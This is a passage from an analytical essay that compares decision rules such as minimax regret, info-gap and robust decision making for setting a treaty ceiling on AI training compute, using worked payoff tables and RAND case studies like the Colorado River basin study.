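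In the third design, inspectors measure algorithmic progress as a signpost, and the ceiling falls by the same amount. If the onset drops from 27 to 26, a ceiling of 25 drops to 24. The distance between them stays the same, so progress no longer affects the choice, and the parties face the original problem, with onsets from 24 to 30. The ceiling starts at 25, and its largest regret is 5 throughout.

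| Policy | Ceiling at the start | Ceiling at the review | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.33 | 23.33 | 6.67 |
| Fixed timetable | 25 | 23.33 | 6.67 |
| Lowered in step with measured progress | 25 | 23 to 25 | 5 |

The advantage of the third design grows with the range of possible progress. Sixtyfold progress a year for two years could lower the onset by about 3.6 orders of magnitude. An unchanged ceiling would then have to start at about 22, with a largest regret of 8. A ceiling lowered in step would still start at 25, with a largest regret of 5.

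The pass count does not reflect this improvement. A ceiling that starts at 25 and falls in step with progress passes in 12 futures, as does a ceiling fixed at 24 or 25. Like the fixed ceiling of 24, it crosses the onset in 3 futures and is too strict in 6. But it never crosses by more than one order of magnitude, whereas a fixed 24 can cross by two and a fixed 25 by three.

Another possible repair is to slow algorithmic progress. RAND calls this a shaping action, one that makes a plan's assumptions less likely to fail. MIRI's proposed limit on new algorithms in monitored runs is an example. If the limit worked perfectly, even with secret research under way, an unchanged ceiling of 25 would have a largest regret of 5 and nobody would need to measure anything.

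A second round of the cycle would look at the remaining failures. When the ceiling is lowered in step with progress, every failure depends on where the onset started. A ceiling that starts at 25 is too high if the onset starts at 24, and too low if it starts at 29 or 30. If the parties could reliably learn whether danger began below 27, they could set the ceiling at 24 if it did and 27 if it did not, adjust either one for progress, and pass in all 21 futures. No such test exists, but the exercise shows that the most useful question for a research programme is whether the onset is in the lower or upper half of the range, not its exact value.

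### When the measurements are wrong

The figure of 5 assumes that inspectors measure progress correctly and that the danger onset falls as fast as whatever they measure. Both assumptions are doubtful. Inspectors would probably track the compute needed to reach a fixed score on some set of tests, and a new training method might have little effect on those tests but greatly affect the capability the treaty is meant to prevent.

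Underestimating progress raises the largest regret much more than overestimating it does. If inspectors overstate progress by one order of magnitude, the ceiling ends up one order too low, and the largest regret rises from 5 to 6. If they miss one order, the ceiling ends up one order too high, and the largest regret rises to 10. If there are two orders of progress and they miss both, it rises to 15, the same as for an unchanged ceiling of 25.

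The adjustable ceiling loses its advantage over a fixed ceiling of 23.33 once inspectors miss a third of an order of magnitude, which is about the average error in Epoch AI's inferred run sizes. Late measurements have the same effect, because at tenfold progress a year, inspectors who are four months behind have also missed a third of an order of magnitude.

Developers would have a reason to hide improvements in their training methods, because every improvement a company reports reduces the compute that it and its competitors may use. The parties would need inspectors who can examine training methods directly, or a default that disadvantages developers who withhold information. For example, the ceiling could fall on a fixed timetable unless developers open their methods to inspection and show that progress has been slower than the timetable assumes.

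The parties can also allow for error in the starting level. If inspectors might miss up to half an order of progress but never overstate it, the best starting ceiling is about 24.6, with a largest regret of about 5.4, which is still lower than with the unchanged ceiling. But if inspectors can measure progress only to within one order in either direction, the largest regret is 6.67 even with the best allowance, and the parties would do as well with the timetable.

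### The Colorado River study

RAND has used RDM in a full study involving several governments. The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people. A 1922 compact and later agreements divide its water among seven American states, and a treaty gives Mexico a share. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began a study of the next 50 years. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's part in it.

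Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) report in the chapter *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the study combined nearly 2,000 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for operating the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical and prehistoric climate records and others from climate models. Reclamation's planning model simulated the river month by month from 2012 to 2060 in each future.

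The analysis focused on two requirements. The four upstream states had to let an average of 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow to the three downstream states over any ten-year period, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Under existing management, both requirements failed in many futures. Scenario discovery traced the downstream failures to a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year combined with an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million.

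The participants then assembled four packages of measures such as conservation, desalination and reuse of wastewater. One package contained every measure, one emphasised reliability, one emphasised the environment, and one contained only the measures common to the last two. In the simulations, a manager started the next project on the list when the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the last five years of flow fell below set values, rather than following a fixed schedule.

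In futures with declining flow, the full and reliability packages left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, at a cost of $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less but had a narrower range of costs, $4.75 to $5.25 billion. The package of common measures limited both cost and protection, but it contained options most participants could accept. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, name urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination among the options that helped consistently. The basin went on to develop the least-regret options.

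Evan Bloom, one of the RAND team, extended the work in 2015 by varying the triggers. Doing nothing had high regret in dry futures and building everything had high regret in wet ones, while the adjustable plans balanced these risks better. But no plan did well in every future. Once the chance of a severe decline in flow reached about 30 percent, the best response was to go beyond the measures in the study, for instance with water pricing and markets. Bloom also simulated a planner who updates her beliefs as the data come in. When flow did decline severely, a planner who gave that outcome a 25 percent chance in 2012 was still not certain of it by 2040. Signposts can take decades to settle a question, and a compute treaty would not have that long.

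Lempert cites the project as an example of RDM helping opposed parties agree on their vulnerabilities and on plans to deal with them. But Matt Jenkins reported for the Water Education Foundation in September 2025 that RAND's presentations baffled the states' water managers. Carly Jerla, who leads Reclamation's long-term planning, doubts that anyone there really understood what was happening. Reclamation still kept developing the approach after RAND left, and in 2023 it put a tool online that let anyone test a plan for the river against 8,400 flow sequences.

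Evidence since then supports the warnings. According to the Water Education Foundation, Reclamation's later analyses suggest that many problems begin when the ten-year average flow drops to 12–13 million acre-feet. Flows over the five years to 2025 were in that range.

But the states could not agree on who should use less water, and by June 2026, in the river's worst water year on record, talks had deadlocked (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). On 21 August the federal government issued its own rules for 2027 and 2028 and a ten-year framework for later ones (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2026, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*). The two big reservoirs had just reached record lows. The steep cuts fall on California, Arizona and Nevada, and opponents can now challenge the decision in court (KUNC, 2026, *Colorado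 is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*).

This is not a fault of RDM, which is not meant to divide up losses. But a compute treaty would have the same problem. Delegations might agree that a ceiling of 25 fails if the onset is low or progress is fast, and still disagree about which countries should give up the most compute. Their disagreement would be harder to resolve because no authority could impose rules on them, as the federal government could when the river states failed to agree.

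### Whether counting futures hides a probability distribution

A ceiling of 25 passes in 12 of the 21 futures, or 57 percent. That is also its chance of passing if all 21 are equally likely, so critics can object that RDM has brought back the equal odds that everyone agreed were arbitrary. Choosing which futures to include then amounts to choosing the odds. If an analyst adds a row for three orders of progress, making 28 futures, a ceiling of 24 passes in 16 and a ceiling of 25 in 15. This breaks the tie between them without any new evidence about AI.

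Lempert acknowledges that RDM studies commonly use a count of this sort, which decision theorists call the domain criterion. He replies that analysts use it mainly to show trade-offs, not to rank policies. They choose futures that are as varied as possible to stress a policy, then show how the choice of policy depends on how likely the troublesome futures are. They can also replace the futures with a set of probability distributions and count those under which a policy does well, which brings RDM close to imprecise probability.

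RAND's work on terrorism insurance is an example of this reply in practice. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and RAND examined whether it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of a very large attack, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover. It plotted these two factors and marked the region where the guarantee saved money. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the guarantee would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured victims nothing. A reader of the plot could reject that assumption without accepting anyone's probability estimates. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant part in the debate.

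The same approach works for the tie between 24 and 25, without using the count of 21. Both ceilings pass if the onset at the review is 25, 26 or 27, and both fail if it is below 24 or above 28. If the onset is 24, only the lower ceiling passes, and if it is 28, only the higher one does. So a delegation that cares only about passing should prefer 25 if it thinks an onset of 28 is more likely than one of 24. A delegation that uses the payoffs in the example should prefer 25 only if it thinks the chance of an onset at 24 or below is under one in six.

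This defence is sound for RDM as RAND describes it, but RAND does not always apply RDM that way. Its summary of the California water plan compares policies by how many of 200 cases each one fails. A drop from 120 failures to 30 is not impressive if the failures it removes were all very unlikely. Comparing counts does not require probabilities when the new plan succeeds in every future where the old one did, and in some others. Analysts should check and report whether this condition holds. Neither a ceiling of 24 nor one of 25 meets it relative to the other.

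The objection does not apply to the comparison of the three redesigned policies, because that comparison used the largest regret, which depends only on the extreme futures. The parties would still have to agree on how low the onset could be and how fast progress could be.

### Proposals for AI governance

Some people in AI governance want the field to adopt these methods. One proposal is for an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of scenarios, which think tanks could use to test their policies. A scenario might combine a blockade of Taiwan with the fate of its chip factories and the size of American chip stockpiles. The proposal acknowledges that think tanks sharing one model might also share its mistakes, and that governments may keep the relevant signposts secret until it is too late to prepare. Another proposal is to simulate governments, companies and users as separate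 agents with their own goals, and use an algorithm to search for policies that hold up across many futures.

A compute treaty would be a good test of RDM, but nobody has a model of how compute leads to danger that is comparable to the model used in the river study. Reclamation already had a detailed model of the dams and reservoirs, along with long records of the river's flow. RDM can use a model that predicts poorly, as long as its range of results includes what will actually happen. Without any record of dangerous systems, it is hard to know whether a model's range does. Lempert adds that the cost of building models already prevents many decision-makers from using RDM.

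Reclamation's experience also shows how search algorithms can go wrong. Its team once set one to minimize the frequency of water shortages over 30 years. The algorithm avoided cuts until Lake Mead was too low to release any water, and the three downstream states lost about a year's supply at once. In the 21-future example, an algorithm set to minimize the frequency of crossings of the danger onset would recommend a ceiling of 22, however much benefit was lost. Reclamation and the states ended up using the software to test plans that people had written.

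## Comparing the ceilings and judging the analysis

How much the choice of method matters depends mostly on how bad it would be to pass the danger onset. The table below gives each rule's ceiling at three harm-to-benefit ratios. Every row assumes proportional harm, onsets from 24 to 30, a ceiling that can take any value, and no algorithmic progress after the treaty takes effect.

| Rule | Ratio 2 | Ratio 6 | Ratio 60 |
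|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Minimax regret, or expected value with equal odds | 27 | 25 | 24.1 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 26 | 24.67 | 24.07 |
| Highest ceiling that E-admissibility allows | 28 | 26 | 24.2 |
| Info-gap, required payoff of 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Info-gap, regret limit of 2.5 | 27 | 26 | 25.8 |

The maxmin and E-admissibility rows use a range of 25 to 75 percent for the chance of an onset below 27. The info-gap rows use a best estimate of 27. Robust decision making has no row because it usually produces a plan for revising a ceiling, and such a plan could start from any figure in the table.

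At a ratio of 2, the ceilings run from 24 to 28, a factor of 10,000 in permitted compute. At a ratio of 60, the ceilings from every rule except info-gap run from 24 to 24.2, a factor of about 1.6. So the choice among those rules matters a great deal to delegations that fear a moderate harm, but hardly at all if they all think passing the onset would be extremely bad.

### Why most of the ceilings converge

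Maximizing expected value means raising the ceiling until the chance that danger begins below it reaches b/h. When h/b is 60, that chance is one in sixty, so if danger is equally likely to begin anywhere from 24 to 30, the ceiling is a tenth of an order of magnitude above 24. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. A ceiling one order of magnitude too high has a regret of h − b, and a ceiling one order too low has a regret of b. As h grows, the ceiling that balances these regrets moves towards the bottom of the range.

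The probability rules and minimax regret agree here because the example gives some probability to onsets as low as 24. If every expert put the chance of an onset below 26 at less than one in sixty, the probability rules would give at least 26 even at a ratio of 60. Minimax regret would still give 24.1 unless the parties also agreed to drop the low onsets from the range.

At high ratios, the range of onsets and ceilings considered therefore matters more than the decision rule. If the parties add an onset and a ceiling of 23 at a ratio of 60, the minimax-regret ceiling falls from 24.1 to about 23.1, a drop about five times the gap between the rules. At a ratio of 2, the same change lowers it by only half an order of magnitude.

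Info-gap with a required payoff does not converge because it doesn't account for how badly a ceiling fails. If danger begins at 24, a ceiling of 25 has a payoff of −5 at a ratio of 6 and −59 at a ratio of 60, but both count only as missing the required payoff of 1. That ceiling's largest regret at a ratio of 60 is 59, compared with 5.9 for the minimax-regret ceiling. If info-gap uses a regret limit instead, the best estimate of 27 keeps its ceiling high no matter how large the harm is.

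### How each ceiling scores under the other rules

A negotiator unsure which rule is right can check how much each ceiling loses under the rules that did not select it. The figures below are for a ratio of 6.

| Ceiling | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Lowest expected payoff | Info-gap robustness, required payoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 6 | 0 | fails |
| 24.67 | −3.33 | 5.33 | 0.33 | fails |
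| 25 | −5 | 5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 26 | −10 | 10 | −1 | 1.17 |
| 27 | −15 | 15 | −3.75 | 0.33 |

The regret and expected-payoff columns change little between 24 and 25. Every column gets worse above 25, so none of these rules supports a ceiling of 26 or 27 at a ratio of 6. A higher required payoff, a lower ratio or a range that starts higher could justify one.

### Reading a ceiling backwards

Proposals for a compute ceiling rarely state a harm-to-benefit ratio, but a reader can work out the ratio a proposed ceiling implies. Under minimax regret, that ratio is the width of the range divided by the distance from the bottom of the range to the ceiling, which is 6/(x − 24) in the example.

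The second column below gives that ratio. The third gives the ratios that would select the same ceiling if the treaty could only use whole powers of ten. The last gives the lowest onset at which minimax regret selects that ceiling, with the ratio held at 6 and the top of the range at 30.

| Ceiling | Implied ratio | Implied ratio, whole powers of ten only | Lowest onset needed at a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
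| 24 | no finite ratio | above 7 | 22.8 |
| 25 | 6 | 3.5 to 7 | 24 |
| 26 | 3 | 2.3 to 3.5 | 25.2 |
| 27 | 2 | 1.75 to 2.3 | 26.4 |

Defending Aguirre's figure of 27 with this range implies that going one order of magnitude past the onset does only as much harm as two orders of magnitude of permitted compute do good. Few people who fear superintelligence would accept that. They can still defend 27 if they believe that the particular danger they want to stop cannot begin below about 26.4, or below about 26.95 at a ratio of 60. Aguirre's ceiling only has to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, so the natural defence is that this danger has a high minimum onset, and critics should ask for the evidence for that.

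If danger cannot begin below 24 and the ceiling can take any value, only the worst-case rule or a very large ratio gives MIRI's figure of 24. An ordinary ratio of 6 also gives 24 if danger might begin at 22.8. MIRI expects better algorithms to lower the point at which danger begins before a treaty takes effect, so it could defend 24 without claiming that the harm is almost infinite.

Expected value offers a quicker check. Anyone who proposes a ceiling should be able to say how likely danger is to begin below it, and that probability times their harm-to-benefit ratio should be about 1. If a delegate puts the chance of danger below 26 at 10 percent and the ratio at 1,000, the product is 100, so a ceiling of 26 is far too high by the delegate's own figures. If the ratio is 3, the product is 0.3 and the ceiling is too low.

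These calculations test whether a proposal is consistent. They do not show what its supporters believe, because the supporters may have chosen the ceiling partly based on what inspectors can detect or what other governments will sign.

### A lake that pollution can tip

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared several of these methods on a simulated lake into which people release pollution. If pollution passes some unknown level, the lake becomes eutrophic (overgrown with algae because of excess nutrients) and may never recover.

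Lempert and Collins compared expected value, the precautionary principle and three versions of robust decision making. The first version gives up some optimal performance in return for less sensitivity to assumptions, the second looks for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three favoured similar strategies. Lempert and Collins found that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the list of available policies is rich enough.

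According to *The Lake Problem*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock had already shown in 2003 that people who maximise expected utility can make the lake collapse periodically if they are uncertain where its threshold lies.

The condition that the list of policies be rich matters for a treaty, because seven fixed ceilings offer little variety. The policies in the lake study had more to adjust. According to *Lab 4*, a course page that sets out the model, each policy has a starting level of pollution, a maximum increase per period and a safety margin. Next year's pollution is either this year's level plus the maximum increase or a target level, whichever is lower. A treaty could copy this with a low starting ceiling, a limit on how fast the ceiling may rise and a margin below the lowest credible onset.

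Raising the ceiling slowly helps only if the danger can be detected early and grows gradually. Suppose the ceiling rises half an order of magnitude at a time and the parties can tell at once when they have passed the onset. With proportional harm, they overshoot by at most half an order of magnitude, so the harm is at most 3. With the lump loss, they lose the full 18 however small the steps are.

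### Two comparisons on one climate model

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compares info-gap and robust decision making by applying both to paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In its model, warming can shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, once carbon dioxide passes an uncertain level. The two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations. They differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains and losses and partial knowledge of probabilities.

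The study covered four emission strategies and 2,662 futures. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich asks why anyone would use a local method on a problem that small, since a computer could check every strategy in every future. He was reviewing a 2011 draft and could not reproduce its results because the draft did not specify the payoffs. His objection is also a good one for ceilings. If the parties can list all the futures they take seriously, they should calculate every cell of the table before they measure distances from a best estimate.

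Sniedovich also quotes the draft as saying that neither method provides a "strict ranking of alternative decisions", a claim that contradicts Ben-Haim's own account. Anyone who reports an info-gap ceiling should therefore say whether it is the ceiling the method ranks highest or only an illustration of trade-offs.

A companion analysis ran three decision rules on the same climate model and also used 2,662 futures. These were all the combinations of eleven values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, eleven for the trend in emissions per unit of output, eleven for the damage if the currents shut down, and two for whether warming affects the currents. The analysis treated every future as equally likely.

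Under the expected-value rule, the recommended emissions cut was about 15 percent in 2015, rising to 40 percent by 2100. Under a rule based only on the worst 1 percent of futures, it started above 20 percent and reached about 80 percent by 2100. The analysts averaged the worst 1 percent because the single worst future kept getting worse as they drew more samples. A compute ceiling based on the single worst future would also depend on how many futures were sampled.

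Two other rules gave intermediate paths. One takes a weighted average of the expected result and the worst results, and the other maximises the expected result while keeping the worst results from falling below a floor. Both rules produced the same set of trade-offs, so choosing a weight amounted to choosing a floor. Near the cautious end, a small further improvement in the worst futures required a large loss of expected value, and the analysts suggest that a decision-maker might stop just short of that point.

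Parties can score each compute ceiling with the weighted average, which is β times the expected payoff plus 1 − β times the lowest payoff, where β is their confidence in equal odds. At a harm-to-benefit ratio of 6, the best ceiling is 30 − 5/β when β is at least 5/6, and otherwise 24, the worst-case ceiling. This gives 25 at full confidence and about 24.4 at 90 percent. The ceiling changes gradually with β, whereas under Hurwicz's mix of the best and worst cases it jumps from 24 to 30.

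The climate analysts also estimated the value of learning in 2075 whether warming affects the currents. The answer hardly changed the path under the expected-value rule, which gave the threshold little weight, or under the most cautious rule, which called for steep emissions cuts either way. For one intermediate strategy, the information was worth roughly 20 percent of world output in 2005. Research on the danger onset could similarly be worth most to delegations whose choice is still open, and least to those that would insist on 24, or on no limit, regardless of the findings.

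### Why measures of robustness disagree

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by splitting each measure into three steps. An analyst first converts raw results into the quantity of interest, such as regret or whether an option meets a target, then chooses which futures to count, such as only the worst one. Finally, the analyst combines those results into a single number, for example by averaging them. Two measures that share more of these steps usually rank options more alike. Rankings also agree when one option beats another in nearly every future.

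They tested this on water supply for Adelaide (72 plans, 125 futures), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 ways of operating the lake, 28 futures) and flood protection for the Waas, an imaginary Dutch river (11 plans, 3,000 futures). For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked two options in the same order.

| Pair of rules | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
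|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and equal odds | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

Minimax regret and equal odds agree closely in all three places, as they do on the compute ceiling. Adelaide's figure in the second row is low because many of the plans never met demand in their worst future. The worst-case rule scored those plans as equal, but minimax regret still distinguished between them.

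Two rules can order most pairs of ceilings the same way and still recommend different ceilings. At a ratio of 6, the worst-case rule and minimax regret agree on 20 of the 21 pairs formed by the seven whole-number ceilings, or 95 percent. They disagree only on the order of 24 and 25, which are the top two ceilings under both rules.

McPhail and colleagues also advise on choosing a measure. If a plan must meet a hard constraint, such as a city's need for water, they suggest counting the futures in which it does. They suggest regret if people worry about paying for more protection than they need. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight an analyst should give to extreme futures. A compute ceiling that is too strict resembles an expensive desalination plant that nobody needs, and one that is too loose could be catastrophic. This advice therefore points towards minimax regret.

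Their scale of caution is less helpful because it gives the worst-case rule and minimax regret the same top rating for risk aversion, even though the two rules give ceilings of 24 and 27 at a ratio of 2. They note that the ratings are subjective. They also exclude info-gap for the same reason as Sniedovich, that it measures robustness only around an expected future.

### Whether an acceptable result is enough

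Robust decision making and info-gap both look for acceptable results across many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a search tacitly relies on probabilities.

They find a partial answer when the analyst counts experts' probability distributions instead of futures. If the evidence does not single out one distribution as correct, counting the distributions under which a policy is acceptable is like taking a committee vote, not estimating which expert is right. This does not work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen. A ceiling that is acceptable under most of a panel's distributions is therefore easier to defend than one that passes in 12 of 21 futures.

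The voting comparison also gives a reason to settle for acceptable results instead of counting how often an option comes out best. Suppose ten experts each vote for a best ceiling. Three put the chance of an onset below 27 at 48 percent, three at 52 percent and four at 30 percent. Under the payoffs in the example, a ceiling of 25 beats 26 by six votes to four. If 25 is replaced with two nearly identical options, 24.95 and 25.05, the six experts who voted for 25 split evenly between them and 26 wins with four votes. If each expert instead approves every ceiling with an expected payoff of at least 0.4, all ten approve both new options and only four approve 26.

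This protection requires a fixed standard. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore object to defining "acceptable" by regret, as RAND usually does, because adding an option can change which of the others count as acceptable. They also think regret misdescribes catastrophe. If nobody could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, it would still be a catastrophe, but every policy would have zero regret. An analyst who uses regret to compare ceilings should therefore report the payoffs too.

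A fixed standard has the same drawback as info-gap's required payoff, because its level determines the ceiling. If the standard is a payoff of at least 0, the ceiling that meets it in the most columns of the payoff table is 24. That ceiling rises to 25 for a payoff of at least 1 and to 26 for at least 2.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that meeting the standard could be a necessary condition, with the final choice made on other grounds. For example, parties might first rule out any ceiling that could bring a payoff below −5, which leaves 24 and 25, and then pick the one with more benefit. They reach no firm verdict on the norm, partly because voting methods that use no standard might work better. They also note that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way.

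### Matching the method to what people know

Parties should choose a method by what they can honestly agree on.

| What the parties agree on | Suitable method | What they still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that danger begins below each ceiling | Expected value | The harm-to-benefit ratio |
| Upper and lower bounds on those chances | A set of probabilities | Where to settle within the band of ceilings |
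| The lowest and highest credible onsets, and a common unit for gains and harms | Minimax regret | Which ceilings to measure regret against |
| The lowest credible onset, an intolerable outcome beyond it, and little value in higher ceilings | Worst case | What counts as credible |
| A need that comes from outside the analysis | Info-gap with a required payoff | How much a failure would matter |
| How to measure progress and revise the ceiling | Robust decision making | The starting ceiling |

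They can also combine rows. For example, a panel might supply bounds on the chance of an onset below 26, delegations might apply minimax regret to the experts' disagreements, and the treaty might then lower the ceiling in step with measured progress.

Agreement on the inputs for one row does not justify using the method in another. Delegations that agree only on the lowest onset cannot justify using minimax regret, which also depends on the highest. At a ratio of 2, for example, raising the highest onset from 30 to 33 raises the minimax-regret ceiling by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

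### What to demand of a recommended ceiling

Anyone who receives a recommended number should ask for the following:

1. The ceiling and the onset range in raw FLOP, for a stated date, with the rules for counting post-training and distillation.
2. The danger that the ceiling should stop, and a person or panel willing to defend each end of the range.
3. The harm-to-benefit ratio, the shape of the harm, and the ceilings that the same method gives at a third of that ratio and at ten times it.
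4. The whole table of payoffs, including any credible future in which a low ceiling does damage, such as one where a state outside the treaty gets ahead.
5. The list of ceilings the analyst compared, and the date when each one joined the list.
6. The result of at least one other kind of rule, with an explanation of any gap. Software such as the *rapid.robustness.analysis package* shows how rankings change when an analyst swaps the measure or the set of futures.
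7. The assumed speed of algorithmic progress, and what happens to the ceiling if progress is faster.
8. The finding that would change the recommendation, and by how much.

A reader needs all of this because an advocate can get very different ceilings from the same facts. With onsets from 24 to 30 and a ratio of 6, an advocate could justify a ceiling of 24 with the worst-case rule, or 30 with Hurwicz's rule and a 15 percent weight on the worst case.

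The clearest sign that an analyst chose a method for its answer is a change of method that keeps the recommendation the same. If a technical panel lowers its range by an order of magnitude and the recommendation stays at 25 because the analyst has switched from minimax regret to info-gap, the analyst probably chose the number first and then a method to support it. Readers can check for this by comparing drafts, where they are available. A chair can prevent it by having delegations use a practice problem with invented figures to agree on a rule before the panel publishes its range.

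An input that nobody can explain is also suspicious, particularly when a small change in it would alter the result. For example, a weight of 15 percent on the worst case gives a ceiling of 30, but a weight of 17 percent gives 24. Other examples are a pass mark that breaks a tie in the analyst's favour, and a range that starts exactly at the ceiling the analyst wanted and is used with the worst-case rule.

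Readers should also check whether the analyst left out low onsets or futures in which a strict ceiling does harm, and whether the list of ceilings includes any that nobody would vote for.

Sensitivity tests can also mislead if the analyst varies only inputs that the rule ignores. For a worst-case ceiling, the useful test is to lower the onset rather than change the harm-to-benefit ratio. For an info-gap ceiling with a required payoff, it is to change the required payoff rather than the best estimate.
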